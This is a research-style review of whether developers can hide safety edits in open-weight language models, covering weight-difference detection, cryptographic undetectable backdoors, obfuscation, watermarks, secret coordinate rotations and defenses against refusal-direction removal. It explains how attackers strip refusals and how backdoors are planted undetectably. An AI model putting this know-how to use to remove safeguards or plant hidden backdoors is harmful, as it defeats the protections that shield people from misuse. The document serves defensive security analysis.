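There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that located a safety edit without using the unedited model. The closest is *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), which used the unedited models. Zhong and Raghunathan took the leading components of the difference between the edited and unedited weights in each layer, then flagged any prompt or answer that activated one of those components unusually strongly. They tried this on three published models that other researchers had trained to forget or block certain content.

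| What the training targeted | Share of cases flagged |
|---|---|
| Harmful content in general | 95% |
| Harry Potter | 91% |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36% |

False alarms on ordinary conversations stayed below 2%. Zhong and Raghunathan also used the same components to restore some of the suppressed behavior, though this worked much better on some models than on others. Comparison can therefore expose real safety edits as well as planted facts. The low figure for hazardous knowledge is weak evidence that the edit is hidden, because that model's unlearning method belongs to a family that typically changes only three matrices. Subtraction identifies those matrices immediately, even if their leading components respond weakly to the forgotten topics.

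Ordinary safety training leaves traces too. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model describe the text that most strongly activated each component of the difference between Llama 3.1 8B and its base model. About 5.5% of the descriptions mentioned refusals, though those components may also do other things. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the directions that most affected safety also strongly affected usefulness, and that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping regions. An attacker who finds these directions may not be able to remove them without making the model worse.

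There is much less evidence that an edit can be detected without the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD directly to the released weights, detection ranged from perfect on some models to almost random on others. The simple check by Boglioni and colleagues barely beat guessing, but it was tested on planted facts rather than safety edits.

Anyone with the weights can also compute a model's activations and look for signs of an edit there. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, found that safety training leaves a measurable structure in activations, and used changes in that structure to detect models with their safeguards removed. The detector missed a fine-tuned model that had lost its safeguards but kept the structure intact. A safety edit might likewise change how a model responds to harmful requests without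 disturbing the structure, and so escape detection.

The factual edits were probably easier to trace than safety edits would be. Youssef and colleagues attribute their success mainly to overfitting, in which the edit makes the inserted answer far more likely than it needs to be. A safety edit doesn't have to force one particular answer, and its effect can be spread across many layers. Of the safety edits described earlier, a low-rank change to a few safety neurons is the most similar to a ROME edit and probably the easiest to trace. Neither rescaling 4% of the weights in every matrix nor fine-tuning necessarily creates a single strong direction, so SVD of the released weights may show little.

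A developer who keeps the unedited checkpoint private and trains the edit to evade known detectors has a reasonable chance of hiding it from them, but future detectors might still find it. Ruling that out would take a mathematical proof, which cryptographers have so far given only for certain kinds of network and certain ways of constructing the weights.

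## What cryptography proves about hiding things in a neural network

Cryptographers have proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor or an ownership mark in certain neural networks so well that no efficient test of the weights will find it, including tests nobody has invented yet. Safety edits, however, serve a different purpose from backdoors and ownership marks.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could replace the agreed training algorithm with a modified one that produces a similar classifier and a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change to it.

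Cryptographers define undetectability with a game. A referee flips a fair coin to choose between an ordinary model and an altered one, and a test must identify which was chosen. If the test is right with probability p, its advantage is |2p − 1|, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect test. In the black-box version, the test can only run the model on inputs, while in the white-box version it also gets every weight, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. An alteration is white-box undetectable if every efficient test has an advantage close to zero, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

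Undetectability can be computational or statistical. If it is computational, the altered and ordinary weights may differ considerably, but detecting the difference would take an impractical amount of computing. Proofs of computational undetectability assume that some mathematical problem is hard, which nobody has proved. If it is statistical, the altered weights follow almost the same probability distribution as ordinary ones, so even unlimited computing doesn't help. The gap between two distributions is their total variation distance, which equals the largest advantage any test can have in telling them apart. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are 0.01 apart. If one of the two is chosen at random and tossed once, someone who sees the result can identify the coin with a probability of at most 50.5%.

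### Hiding a key in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for networks that begin with a layer of random weights. In their main example, neuron i computes cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)), where x is the input, gᵢ is a random weight vector and bᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the weight on each cosine, and the network classifies the input by the sign of the weighted sum.

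The dishonest trainer picks a secret key k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a half-integer such as −½, ½ or 1½. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus some number of whole turns. This reverses the sign of every cosine, and therefore of their total, which flips the decision. Along the direction of k, the weights lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, but in other directions they look like random numbers. Finding the layers without knowing the direction is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie much of post-quantum cryptography.

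Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary Python libraries. Adding the real key to 64-number inputs reversed 87% of decisions, and 99.8% after they tightened one parameter. A random fake key reversed about 49%, as expected by chance. None of their six statistical tests distinguished the altered model from a clean one. They note that they chose the sizes for convenience, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not that it would resist a serious attempt to find the key.

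### A backdoor that even unlimited computing can't reliably detect

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved the statistical version for networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix A of random numbers from a normal distribution. It turns n input numbers into a much smaller number, m, and stays frozen while the other layers train.
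- The later layers never stretch or shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

The trainer picks a random list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, then draws the matrix A so that Az is almost zero. For example, if a row of A is (0.7, 1.9, −1.2) and z is (1, −1, −1), that row's output is 0.7 − 1.9 + 1.2 = 0. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the trainer can change every entry of any input x by adding z, and the model will still give nearly the same result.

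This is hard to detect because ordinary random matrices also have lists like z. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of signs. For any one of them, a given output shrinks to a small fraction κ of its usual size with probability roughly κ, so all m outputs do with probability roughly κᵐ. The expected number of such lists is about 2ⁿκᵐ, which stays above 1 until κ falls to around 2^(−n/m). An ordinary random matrix therefore very probably has a list that shrinks the outputs this much, but nobody knows which one it is, while the dishonest trainer knows theirs because they chose it first.

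Drawing the matrix this way slightly favors matrices with many such lists. Bogdanov and colleagues showed that the number of lists varies little from one matrix to another. The total variation distance between honest and altered models is therefore of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. They measure the trainer's advantage by comparing the closest pair of outputs that anyone else can efficiently produce with the trainer's own. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this ratio is at least about

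2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. The ratio depends on the assumption that lattice problems are hard, but the bound on detection doesn't depend on any such assumption.

If n is 10,000 and m is 100, √(m/n) is 0.1 and 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰. Dividing by √(nm), which is 1,000, still leaves a factor of 10²⁷ before any distortion. An advantage of 0.1 means a test picks the right answer 55% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues also found a simple test with an advantage of this order. It sums the squares of the entries in A, and the total tends to be slightly low because the trainer has squashed the matrix in one direction.

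The guarantee is weaker at practical sizes. A demonstration on pictures of clothing used a first layer that reduces 784 numbers to 256. At that size, √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8, so the formulas guarantee almost nothing. In a separate experiment with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted list gave an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached only 0.03. But the planted list shrinks the outputs far more than the best list for a matrix with nothing planted in it would, so the statistical guarantee no longer applies. The researchers think such a list may still be computationally undetectable but haven't proved it.

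### Hiding a change in a trained network

A developer makes a safety edit to already-trained weights, and nobody can write down the distribution of ordinary trained weights. Without that distribution, "looks like an ordinary model" has no exact meaning. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* by constructing their own ordinary models for comparison.

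The construction starts with a trained image classifier and a secret direction s that has only a few nonzero entries. In each of the final layers, it adds a random multiple of s to some columns of the weight matrix, which is a rank-one change, and then adds random noise to the same columns. The comparison model has the noise but not the rank-one change. If the noise is too weak to change any of the classifier's answers, any sound detector has to pass the comparison model as clean. Telling the two modified models apart means deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched along an unknown direction with few nonzero entries. This is the sparse principal component problem, which cryptographers believe is hard at the settings the proof uses.

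On one standard set of images, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across three sets of images, three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. This is the closest existing result to a proof about hidden edits, since it hides a compact change to a trained model from someone who has all the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) comes closer to modern networks by using directions a network has already learned, but it conjectures undetectability instead of proving it.

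The construction by Choudhary and colleagues may still hide something from someone who has the unedited checkpoint. Subtracting the old weights reveals which columns changed, but the difference in those columns is noise containing a hidden direction, and finding that direction is still the same hard problem. This doesn't help a developer much, because someone with the old columns can copy them back.

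### Program obfuscation

Cryptographers also study how to scramble a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. An ideal obfuscator would make having the program's code no more useful than being able to send the program inputs and see its outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their counterexample is, roughly, a program that reveals a secret when its input is the code of a program that behaves the same way. Someone who has the scrambled code can feed it to itself and learn the secret, while someone who can only send inputs has no such code to send. The result doesn't rule out obfuscating particular programs, and a language model isn't much like the counterexample.

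Researchers then turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses this to hide backdoors. The method converts a trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The backdoor is white-box undetectable, and seeing it used doesn't help anyone else use it. But the proof assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models too, since otherwise the obfuscation itself would look suspicious.

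In principle, this kind of obfuscation suits hidden safety edits better than any other method here. If a developer could write the same safeguard in either of two places, with identical behavior and equal size, no efficient attacker could tell from the obfuscated model which place the developer had used. Obfuscation could also protect the dangerous knowledge itself. If some equally large program gave exactly the same answers without containing that knowledge, no efficient attacker could reliably extract it from the obfuscated model, because an attack that did so would tell the two obfuscated programs apart. However, nobody knows whether such a program exists for a real language model, and obfuscation would not stop prompts that already get past the safeguard.

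The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues describe constructions that use indistinguishability obfuscation as far from practical. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token it produces, which amounts to trillions of logic gates before any obfuscation. The obfuscated model would probably also be useless for honest fine-tuning, one of the main reasons people want open weights.

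### Undetectable doesn't mean unremovable

Someone who can't find a hidden change may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program P that is supposed to add and subtract whole numbers modulo a fixed number but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results. Each of these three queries is random on its own, so the chance that P gets any of them wrong is at most about 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum, even if P is wrong about x + y itself, and the user never learns which inputs P gets wrong.

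Goldwasser and colleagues extended this method to machine learning. Their procedures run the suspect model without needing to see its weights, and guarantee an output essentially the same as that of a clean model chosen independently of the suspect one. The user can check the suspect model's overall accuracy with a few samples, so the only security assumption is that the task's correct answers nearly follow a known kind of simple rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a function built from a few strong repeating patterns.

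For a linear rule, the procedure picks random pairs of points in line with the input of interest, runs the model on them and extrapolates from each pair of outputs to that input. It repeats this several times and takes the median. Longer inputs don't require more runs, but they do increase the error. For inputs of 1,000 numbers, guaranteeing an answer within 0.1 requires the model to be within 0.000005 on most inputs. Nobody has found a comparable rule for correct answers to questions in ordinary language, so an attacker can't use these theorems to strip a safety edit from a language model. But for language models too, a proof that an edit is undetectable gives no assurance that it can't be removed.

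Removing a backdoor without detecting it also has limits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which the attacker's trigger is random. It concludes that when computing power is limited, defense is easier than learning the task from scratch, but impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation.

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark designed to be hard to remove. It adds a small random number to the score the model gives each token in its vocabulary. These numbers form the key, and anyone who has it can recognize text from the model. An attacker without the key has to guess a direction in a space with one dimension per token, and almost any guess is nearly at right angles to the key. Removing the mark therefore takes a change nearly √n times as large as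 the mark, where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, √n is about 224, and a change that large ruins the text. In the paper's experiments, the strongest attack had to reduce the text's quality score to 0 out of 100 before detection fell to 50%.

This is evidence that a secret key can make a weight change hard to undo. But the proof assumes the attacker is uncertain about the original weights in a particular way, and for marks detected from text, it covers only attackers who alter the same scores in the last layer. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under assumptions they consider natural, no watermark can resist every attacker who accepts a small loss of quality. Fine-tuning can also weaken these marks. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested several watermarks for open-weight models, including one called "Unremovable", and all became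 harder to detect as training continued.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that they can convert any network into a slightly deeper one that behaves identically but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. The conversion adds enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect. The theorem covers only gradient descent on the converted network's weights, and an attacker can still change the network in other ways. But it shows that a change can resist one common method of removal without being hidden.

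### How a safeguard differs from a backdoor

The proofs about backdoors depend on premises that a safety edit mostly fails to meet. The most important is that the altered model appears to behave like the original. In the black-box construction by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the two models differ. But a safeguard has to change how the model responds to an attacker, who knows which requests to try.

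A safety edit that works therefore can't be undetectable in the usual sense. Suppose the edited model refuses a certain harmful request 95% of the time and the unedited one refuses it 5% of the time. A test that sends the request and guesses "edited" after a refusal has an advantage of 0.9. If the total variation distance between the edited and unedited models were 0.1, the edit could change the refusal rate by at most 10 percentage points.

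A developer could reply that they only meant to hide the edit's location, not its existence. The location would count as hidden if an attacker given two models with the same safeguard in different places could not tell which is which. This definition is sensible and a working safeguard could meet it, but none of these backdoor proofs establishes that a safety edit in a language model does. Keyed changes of coordinates are one attempt to hide this kind of secret.

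The attacker's goal also differs from the bank's. The bank wants to know whether its classifier has a backdoor, and the proofs show that it can't find out. Someone attacking a safeguard already knows it is there and wants to remove it, which they can do without solving the detection problem.

An attacker with an open-weight model can tell whether they have removed its safety edits by sending the same harmful requests before and after changing the weights and counting the refusals. A bank that tries to clean a backdoor out of its classifier can't run a similar test, because it doesn't have the key that activates the backdoor. This is why Goldwasser and colleagues needed a proof that their cleaning works. People who try to remove a secret watermark have the same problem as the bank.

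For this reason, the theory fits ownership marks much better than safeguards. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using their hidden list z to prove who trained a model. This works because z has no visible effect until the trainer reveals it.

### Does seeing the refusals reveal the location?

One objection is that the attacker learns from this feedback whether the safeguard is gone but not where it is. A thief can check whether a safe is open after every guess, but a long combination is still hard to find. Similarly, in neural networks, anyone can check a proposed list z by multiplying it by A, yet the search algorithms that Bogdanov and colleagues tried came nowhere near the planted one, even with partial feedback on whether each new list made the output smaller.

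The objection is right that being able to check a guess easily doesn't mean the edits are easy to find. Identifying ten randomly chosen neurons takes 166 bits of information, and a test that shows only whether the model refused gives at most one bit, so finding them takes at least 166 such tests.

But attackers can also measure the probability of a refusal, and standard training software can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect it, for all the weights at once. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the model. A developer would have to make all those measurements uninformative. The networks that gradient descent can't change suggest this is possible, but they do it in a way that also blocks honest fine-tuning.

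The objection's bigger weakness is the assumption that the attacker needs to know where the edit is. Almost no lists of signs make Az tiny, so someone searching for z has very few targets. Someone attacking a safeguard, however, can use any change that stops the refusals and leaves the model useful. The feedback can lead them to such a change without revealing the edit's location.

The objection is stronger for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge. An attacker can easily see that a model now answers questions about a dangerous subject, but may not know enough to tell whether the answers are true. For refusals, the attacker can check success directly. A useful proof would therefore have to show that every change that removes the refusals is hard to find or ruins the model, which a proof that the edit's location stays secret doesn't do.

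## Hiding the coordinates in which an edit is simple

A developer can often change nearly every number in a model's weights while keeping the model's answers exactly the same. Researchers call such a change a parameter symmetry. The simplest one reorders the neurons in an MLP. If a developer swaps two neurons, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the model still produces the same output even though the stored matrices are different.

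The developer can therefore use a secret key to choose which version of the weights to publish. Everyone can run the published model, but only someone with the key knows the coordinates in which the safety edit was simple. In *Secret Coordinates*, a 2026 report for an MIT course, Choi works out how much protection this gives.

### Two matrices and a rotation

Choi's main example is a simplified model with two matrices, which computes BAx. The matrix A turns the input x into a list of d hidden numbers, and B turns that list into the output. The key is a random rotation R, which turns every list in space without changing its length. Its transpose Rᵀ turns the list back, so RᵀR is the identity matrix I. The developer publishes

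A′ = RA and B′ = BRᵀ.

The published model computes B′A′x = BRᵀRAx = BAx, the same as before.

Suppose the hidden numbers are (3, 1) and B outputs the first, which is 3. After a 45-degree rotation, the hidden numbers are about (1.41, 2.83), and B′ multiplies each by 0.71 and adds the results, which again gives 3. The output depends on only one hidden number in the original coordinates but on both in the published ones.

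### The edit-forgery game

Choi defines the protection through a game. A challenger picks a model and a random key, publishes the rewritten weights and sets an editing task with a passing score. Someone with the key can undo the rewriting, make the edit in the original coordinates and apply the rewriting again. The attacker has only the published weights, a permitted family of edits and a budget, and wins by reaching the passing score within the budget. Removing a safeguard is an edit, so it can be the attacker's task.

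The protection is then the ratio of the least effort an attacker needs to the least effort someone with the key needs, and it depends heavily on which edits the attacker may use. For the same release, the ratio can be huge against an attacker who only rescales individual hidden numbers but too small to be useful against one who retrains whole matrices. Choi describes three levels of attacker, from users of standard tools to codebreakers who try to recover the key.

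The theorem concerns edits that rescale each hidden number separately. Such an edit changes the model to B(I + D)Ax, where D is a diagonal matrix (all entries off the main diagonal are zero), so it takes only d numbers to specify. In the published coordinates, the same edit is RDRᵀ, which generally has d² nonzero entries, so an attacker who keeps using diagonal edits is applying them in the wrong coordinates.

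This is easy to check by hand for d = 2. Let D be diag(1, −1), which doubles the first hidden number and deletes the second. After a 45-degree rotation it becomes

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

All of the target's nonzero entries are now off the diagonal, so the attacker's best diagonal edit is to do nothing. Choi measures success by the share of the target's squared entries that the attacker's edit captures, which here is 0%. For a rotation by angle θ, the captured share is cos²(2θ), which is 100% at 0 or 90 degrees and averages 50% over all angles.

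For larger d, Choi proves that the average captured share is

2 / (d + 2).

To see why, let s₁, s₂, … be the diagonal entries of D. Each diagonal entry of RDRᵀ is an average of the sᵢ, weighted by the squares of the numbers in one row of R. If the sᵢ add up to zero, the positive and negative ones nearly cancel in this average. The square of each diagonal entry, averaged over all rotations, is then 2/(d(d + 2)) times the sum of the sᵢ². The squares of all d diagonal entries therefore add up, on average, to 2/(d + 2) of that sum. This is 50% for d = 2, as above, and about 0.05% for d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B.

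The theorem requires D to be trace-free, meaning its diagonal entries add to zero. Otherwise, part of the edit scales all the hidden numbers equally, and that part is the same in any coordinates. For example, diag(3, 1) is a uniform scaling of 2 plus diag(1, −1). The uniform part accounts for 8 of the 10 units of squared size, so a diagonal edit captures 90% on average. An edit that switches off ten hidden numbers out of 4,096 is not trace-free either, but its uniform part is so small that a diagonal edit captures only about 0.3%.

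These percentages describe the edited model's behavior only if we also assume that the hidden numbers are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that B preserves lengths. In a real model, some directions matter far more than others, so capturing 0.05% of the entries could produce much more or much less than 0.05% of the intended change in output.

Choi also considers edits confined to blocks of hidden numbers, such as a transformer's attention heads. If the key thoroughly mixes H equal blocks, an attacker who edits blocks in the published coordinates captures about 1/H of the target. With 32 blocks that is about 3%, so the protection is much weaker than for diagonal edits.

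### What a change of coordinates can't hide

As Choi notes, secret coordinates make an edit look dense but don't change its rank. For example, diag(1, 0) affects one hidden number. After a 45-degree rotation, all four entries are ½. Like any rank-one matrix, the result can still be written as the outer product of two vectors, in this case (1, 1) and (½, ½). A change of coordinates turns each rank-one component into another rank-one component, so an edit of rank 10 keeps rank 10.

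An attacker can therefore train an unrestricted low-rank edit instead of a diagonal one. In Choi's simulations, this recovered the whole hidden edit once the attacker's edit had at least the same rank. The attacker must train about 2d² parameters if the hidden edit affects all d hidden numbers, and about 2ds if it affects only s of them.

| Edit to a layer with 4,096 hidden numbers | Parameters with the key | Parameters without the key | Latter as a share of an 8-billion-parameter model |
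|---|---|---|---|
| All hidden numbers, separately | 4,096 | 33.6 million | 0.4% |
| Ten hidden numbers | 10 | 81,920 | 0.001% |
| 32 separate blocks | 524,288 | 16.8 million | 0.2% |

The parameter ratio in the first two rows is 8,192, mainly because editing with the key takes so few parameters. People who fine-tune a whole model of this size adjust about 240 times as many parameters as the table's largest entry, 33.6 million. The attacker needs at most half of that 33.6 million, because the figure assumes an update written as the product of two square matrices, and a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can hold any such edit.

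A rotation also doesn't hide an edit from SVD, which splits a matrix into components of different strengths. Multiplying a matrix by a rotation leaves these strengths, called singular values, unchanged. If a strong edit creates an unusually strong component, that component is just as strong in the published weights, and deleting it there affects the model just as deleting it from the original weights would. Secret coordinates therefore mislead an attacker who looks for particular neurons, but not one who looks for directions. Choi accordingly lists full fine-tuning and direct manipulation of the activations among the attacks this defense doesn't address.

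### Which changes real transformers allow

Choi's evidence comes from simplified linear models. A transformer has nonlinear steps between many of its matrices, and these limit which changes of coordinates preserve its function.

The limits are tightest inside the MLP, where an activation function acts on each neuron separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if the developer first rotates (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), ReLU doesn't change it, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this restricts the developer to discrete changes such as reordering the neurons. Certain designs also allow some rescaling. An edit to ten neurons is still an edit to ten neurons after reordering, so Choi's theorem gives it no protection.

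Attention is more flexible. Each head compares two lists of numbers, a query and a key (unrelated to the secret key), by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The developer can apply an invertible matrix to one list and a compensating matrix to the other without changing the sum. A similar pair of changes works for the head's value and output matrices, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) adds that whole heads can swap places.

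Many current models, however, rotate queries and keys according to each word's position. Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that this restricts the changes available for queries and keys, although scaling a whole head still works. The rotation doesn't affect the value and output matrices. In models where several heads share keys and values, those heads also have to share a change.

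Llama 3.1 8B has 128 hidden numbers per head. At that size, 2/(d + 2) is about 1.5%, and one dense matrix covering the whole head has only 16,384 entries. Choi's result for blocks is harder to transfer because different heads attend to different parts of the text. A developer generally can't mix heads without changing what the model does, and Choi warns against assuming they can.

The closest match to Choi's large rotation is in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a developer can rotate this list if they also adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it. Many models divide the list by a measure of its length before each layer, and a rotation doesn't change that length. An older rescaling method also subtracts the average of the entries. This treats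 one direction differently from the others, so the developer first has to rewrite the model in an equivalent form without that step.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) shows that the same rotation has to apply throughout the model. Every layer adds to the same list of numbers, so they must all use the same coordinates.

| Part of the model | Main changes that preserve the function | What they do to a hidden edit |
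|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Reordering, sometimes rescaling | An edit to ten neurons still affects only ten |
| Queries and keys in one head | Invertible matrices, restricted by position encoding | Spread it within the head, where allowed |
| Values and outputs in one head | Invertible matrices | Spread it over the head's hidden numbers |
| Residual stream | One rotation for all layers | Spread it over the full width of the model |

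This list may be incomplete. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) fully characterizes the symmetries of multi-head attention but leaves the full set for a transformer block to future work. For now, a developer could hide the coordinates of an edit to the residual stream or a head's values, but not of an edit to MLP neurons, where several published safety edits are.

### Making the published weights hard to train

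A developer can also use the key to stretch some directions and shrink others. In the two-matrix model, this means publishing SA and BS⁻¹, where S is invertible but isn't a rotation. The attacker can still represent any edit, but may have trouble finding it with ordinary training.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1. The developer publishes 1,000 and 0.001 instead, which have the same product. Under ordinary gradient descent, a training step on the second weight now changes the product a million times as much as before, and a step on the first changes it a millionth as much. An attacker therefore has to use tiny steps to keep training stable. In Choi's simulations, training in such coordinates was much less effective with the same budget.

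*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea on real language models, without a secret key. Its method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a huge factor and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. The paper applies it to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning restored the knowledge within about 120 steps at every training speed tested. With a factor of 10,000, every attempt to restore it made the model collapse. Blocking training on harmful answers just as reliably required a factor of one million. Scores on ordinary tests changed by at most one percentage point, even at a factor of one billion.

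But Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who understands the method can restore fast training by adding layers to the model. The extra work is proportional to the number of added layers and grows only with the logarithm of the developer's factor, so raising the factor from a thousand to a million only about doubles that work. They also acknowledge that an attacker could do something even simpler and recombine the layers SpecDef separated. The defense stops people who fine-tune the model in the usual way, including those who would weaken its safeguards by accident, but not attackers who understand how it works.

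Stretching can also mislead attackers who try to locate the edit by ranking a model's components on how strongly small changes to their weights would affect refusals. Kim proves that, under mild conditions, function-preserving scaling can produce any ranking of attention heads by raw gradient size. In 66 tests on text classifiers, typically only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three after rescaling. In another test, two identically behaving versions of a classifier led to different choices of which heads to delete. After those deletions, one version scored 51% and the other 95%.

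This is an obstacle for a careless attacker, and unlike Choi's theorem it applies to complete transformers, but it is easy to correct. In all of Kim's tests, bringing each pair of matrices to a standard balance before measuring restored identical decisions. So did switching components off and observing the output, a method that doesn't depend on coordinates.

### Recovering the key from a related model

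Researchers have used the same symmetries to stop people from merging a published model with others by averaging their weights, which works only if the models use matching coordinates. Wang and colleagues proposed MergeLock, which applies secret invertible matrices to a model's attention layers. They tested whether an attacker could realign the protected model by finding the best rotation. In most cases this recovered only a few percentage points of accuracy, and they concluded that the defense was robust.

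Nine months later, *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that recovers nearly all the lost performance. The attack requires the public model from which the protected one was fine-tuned, but no training data and no knowledge of which defense the developer used. On Qwen2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, MergeLock reduced the merged model's average score from 49.1 to 2.3, and the attack brought it back to 49.0. Fine-tuning usually changes weights very little, by a hundredth to a thousandth of their size in the models tested. The protected weights are therefore almost exactly the public weights in different coordinates, and the attacker can calculate the change of coordinates.

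A developer can make this harder by moving the weights further from the public model during fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues did this with a small vision model, their attack recovered an average accuracy of 27%, compared with 67% for an unprotected merge. The model's own accuracy fell by less than one point. They didn't test an attack adapted to this countermeasure.

The reference doesn't have to be the model's immediate predecessor. Zhang and Goldstein estimate the rotation between two related models by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. In one test they threw away a small model's embeddings and trained new ones for a different vocabulary. After about 5 billion tokens of training, their method matched all 896 coordinates to the original model's.

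Keeping the unedited checkpoint private may therefore not be enough to hide a safety edit. If the developer also publishes a base model or an earlier version, an attacker may be able to align it with the edited model and then compare their weights directly. Using a different key for each release doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only needs the rotation that maps one release to the other. A developer who trains from scratch and publishes a single model avoids the problem, but can never publish a closely related model.

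### Disguised weights on users' devices

Companies that put private models on phones and laptops have tried similar transformations for another purpose, to keep the weights confidential. A small secure area of the device holds the keys, while an ordinary graphics chip does most of the computation on disguised weights. The secure area then corrects the results. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined seven such schemes and found that each disguises the weights with one or more of the same four operations:

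- changing a small number of entries
- adding a low-rank matrix
- rescaling columns
- reordering columns

Any combination of these operations leaves the directions of the columns largely exposed. Doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which points the same way, and moving a column elsewhere in the matrix doesn't change its direction either. Changing a few of a column's entries barely changes its direction. Adding a low-rank matrix can change a column only within a small subspace, so the rest of the column stays visible.

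Zhou and colleagues used these traces to build copies of the protected models. The attack needs the public model that the protected one was fine-tuned from, up to 1% of the task data and, for some schemes, several disguised versions of the same weights. Across ten combinations of model and task, the copies averaged about 90% accuracy. Attackers with the undisguised weights reached 91%, and attackers who fine-tuned the public model without the disguised weights reached 63%. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters.

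Changing the keys often can weaken these schemes, even though it normally improves security. Each new key gives the attacker another view of the same weights, and comparing several views reveals information hidden in any single one.

The results apply only partly to hidden safety edits. Someone who attacks a private model wants a working copy, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model already has. Open-weight models also have no secure area to correct the computation, so the developer can't use the two operations that add something to the weights. The developer can still use rescaling and reordering, but these leave column directions intact. Choi's rotation mixes columns or rows, so it doesn't have this weakness.

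Zhou and colleagues added operations that mix both columns and rows. This lowered the copies' average accuracy to 62%, about what an attacker gets without the disguised weights. But they tested only the attack they had built for the older schemes. Guo and colleagues' success against MergeLock, which also mixes columns, gives some reason to expect that an adapted attack would do better.

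## Decoys that mislead an attacker

Secret locations and secret coordinates are meant to keep an attacker from finding anything useful. A developer can also plant decoys to mislead the attacker. Security engineers call this defensive deception, and it suits defenders who can't keep intruders out but can still influence what they learn.

Much of the work on language models responds to one attack, which is also the standard attack in the experiments below. The attacker compares a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, treats the difference as an estimate of the refusal direction, and deletes that direction from the model, all without looking for edited weights. This takes a few hundred prompts and no training, and public tools do it in minutes on consumer hardware.

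### Hiding, misdirecting and corrupting

A developer can respond to the standard attack by hiding the refusal signal, so that the attacker estimates it poorly, or by misdirecting the search, so that the attacker confidently deletes the wrong thing. The developer can also let the attacker remove the refusals but corrupt the answers that the altered model then gives.

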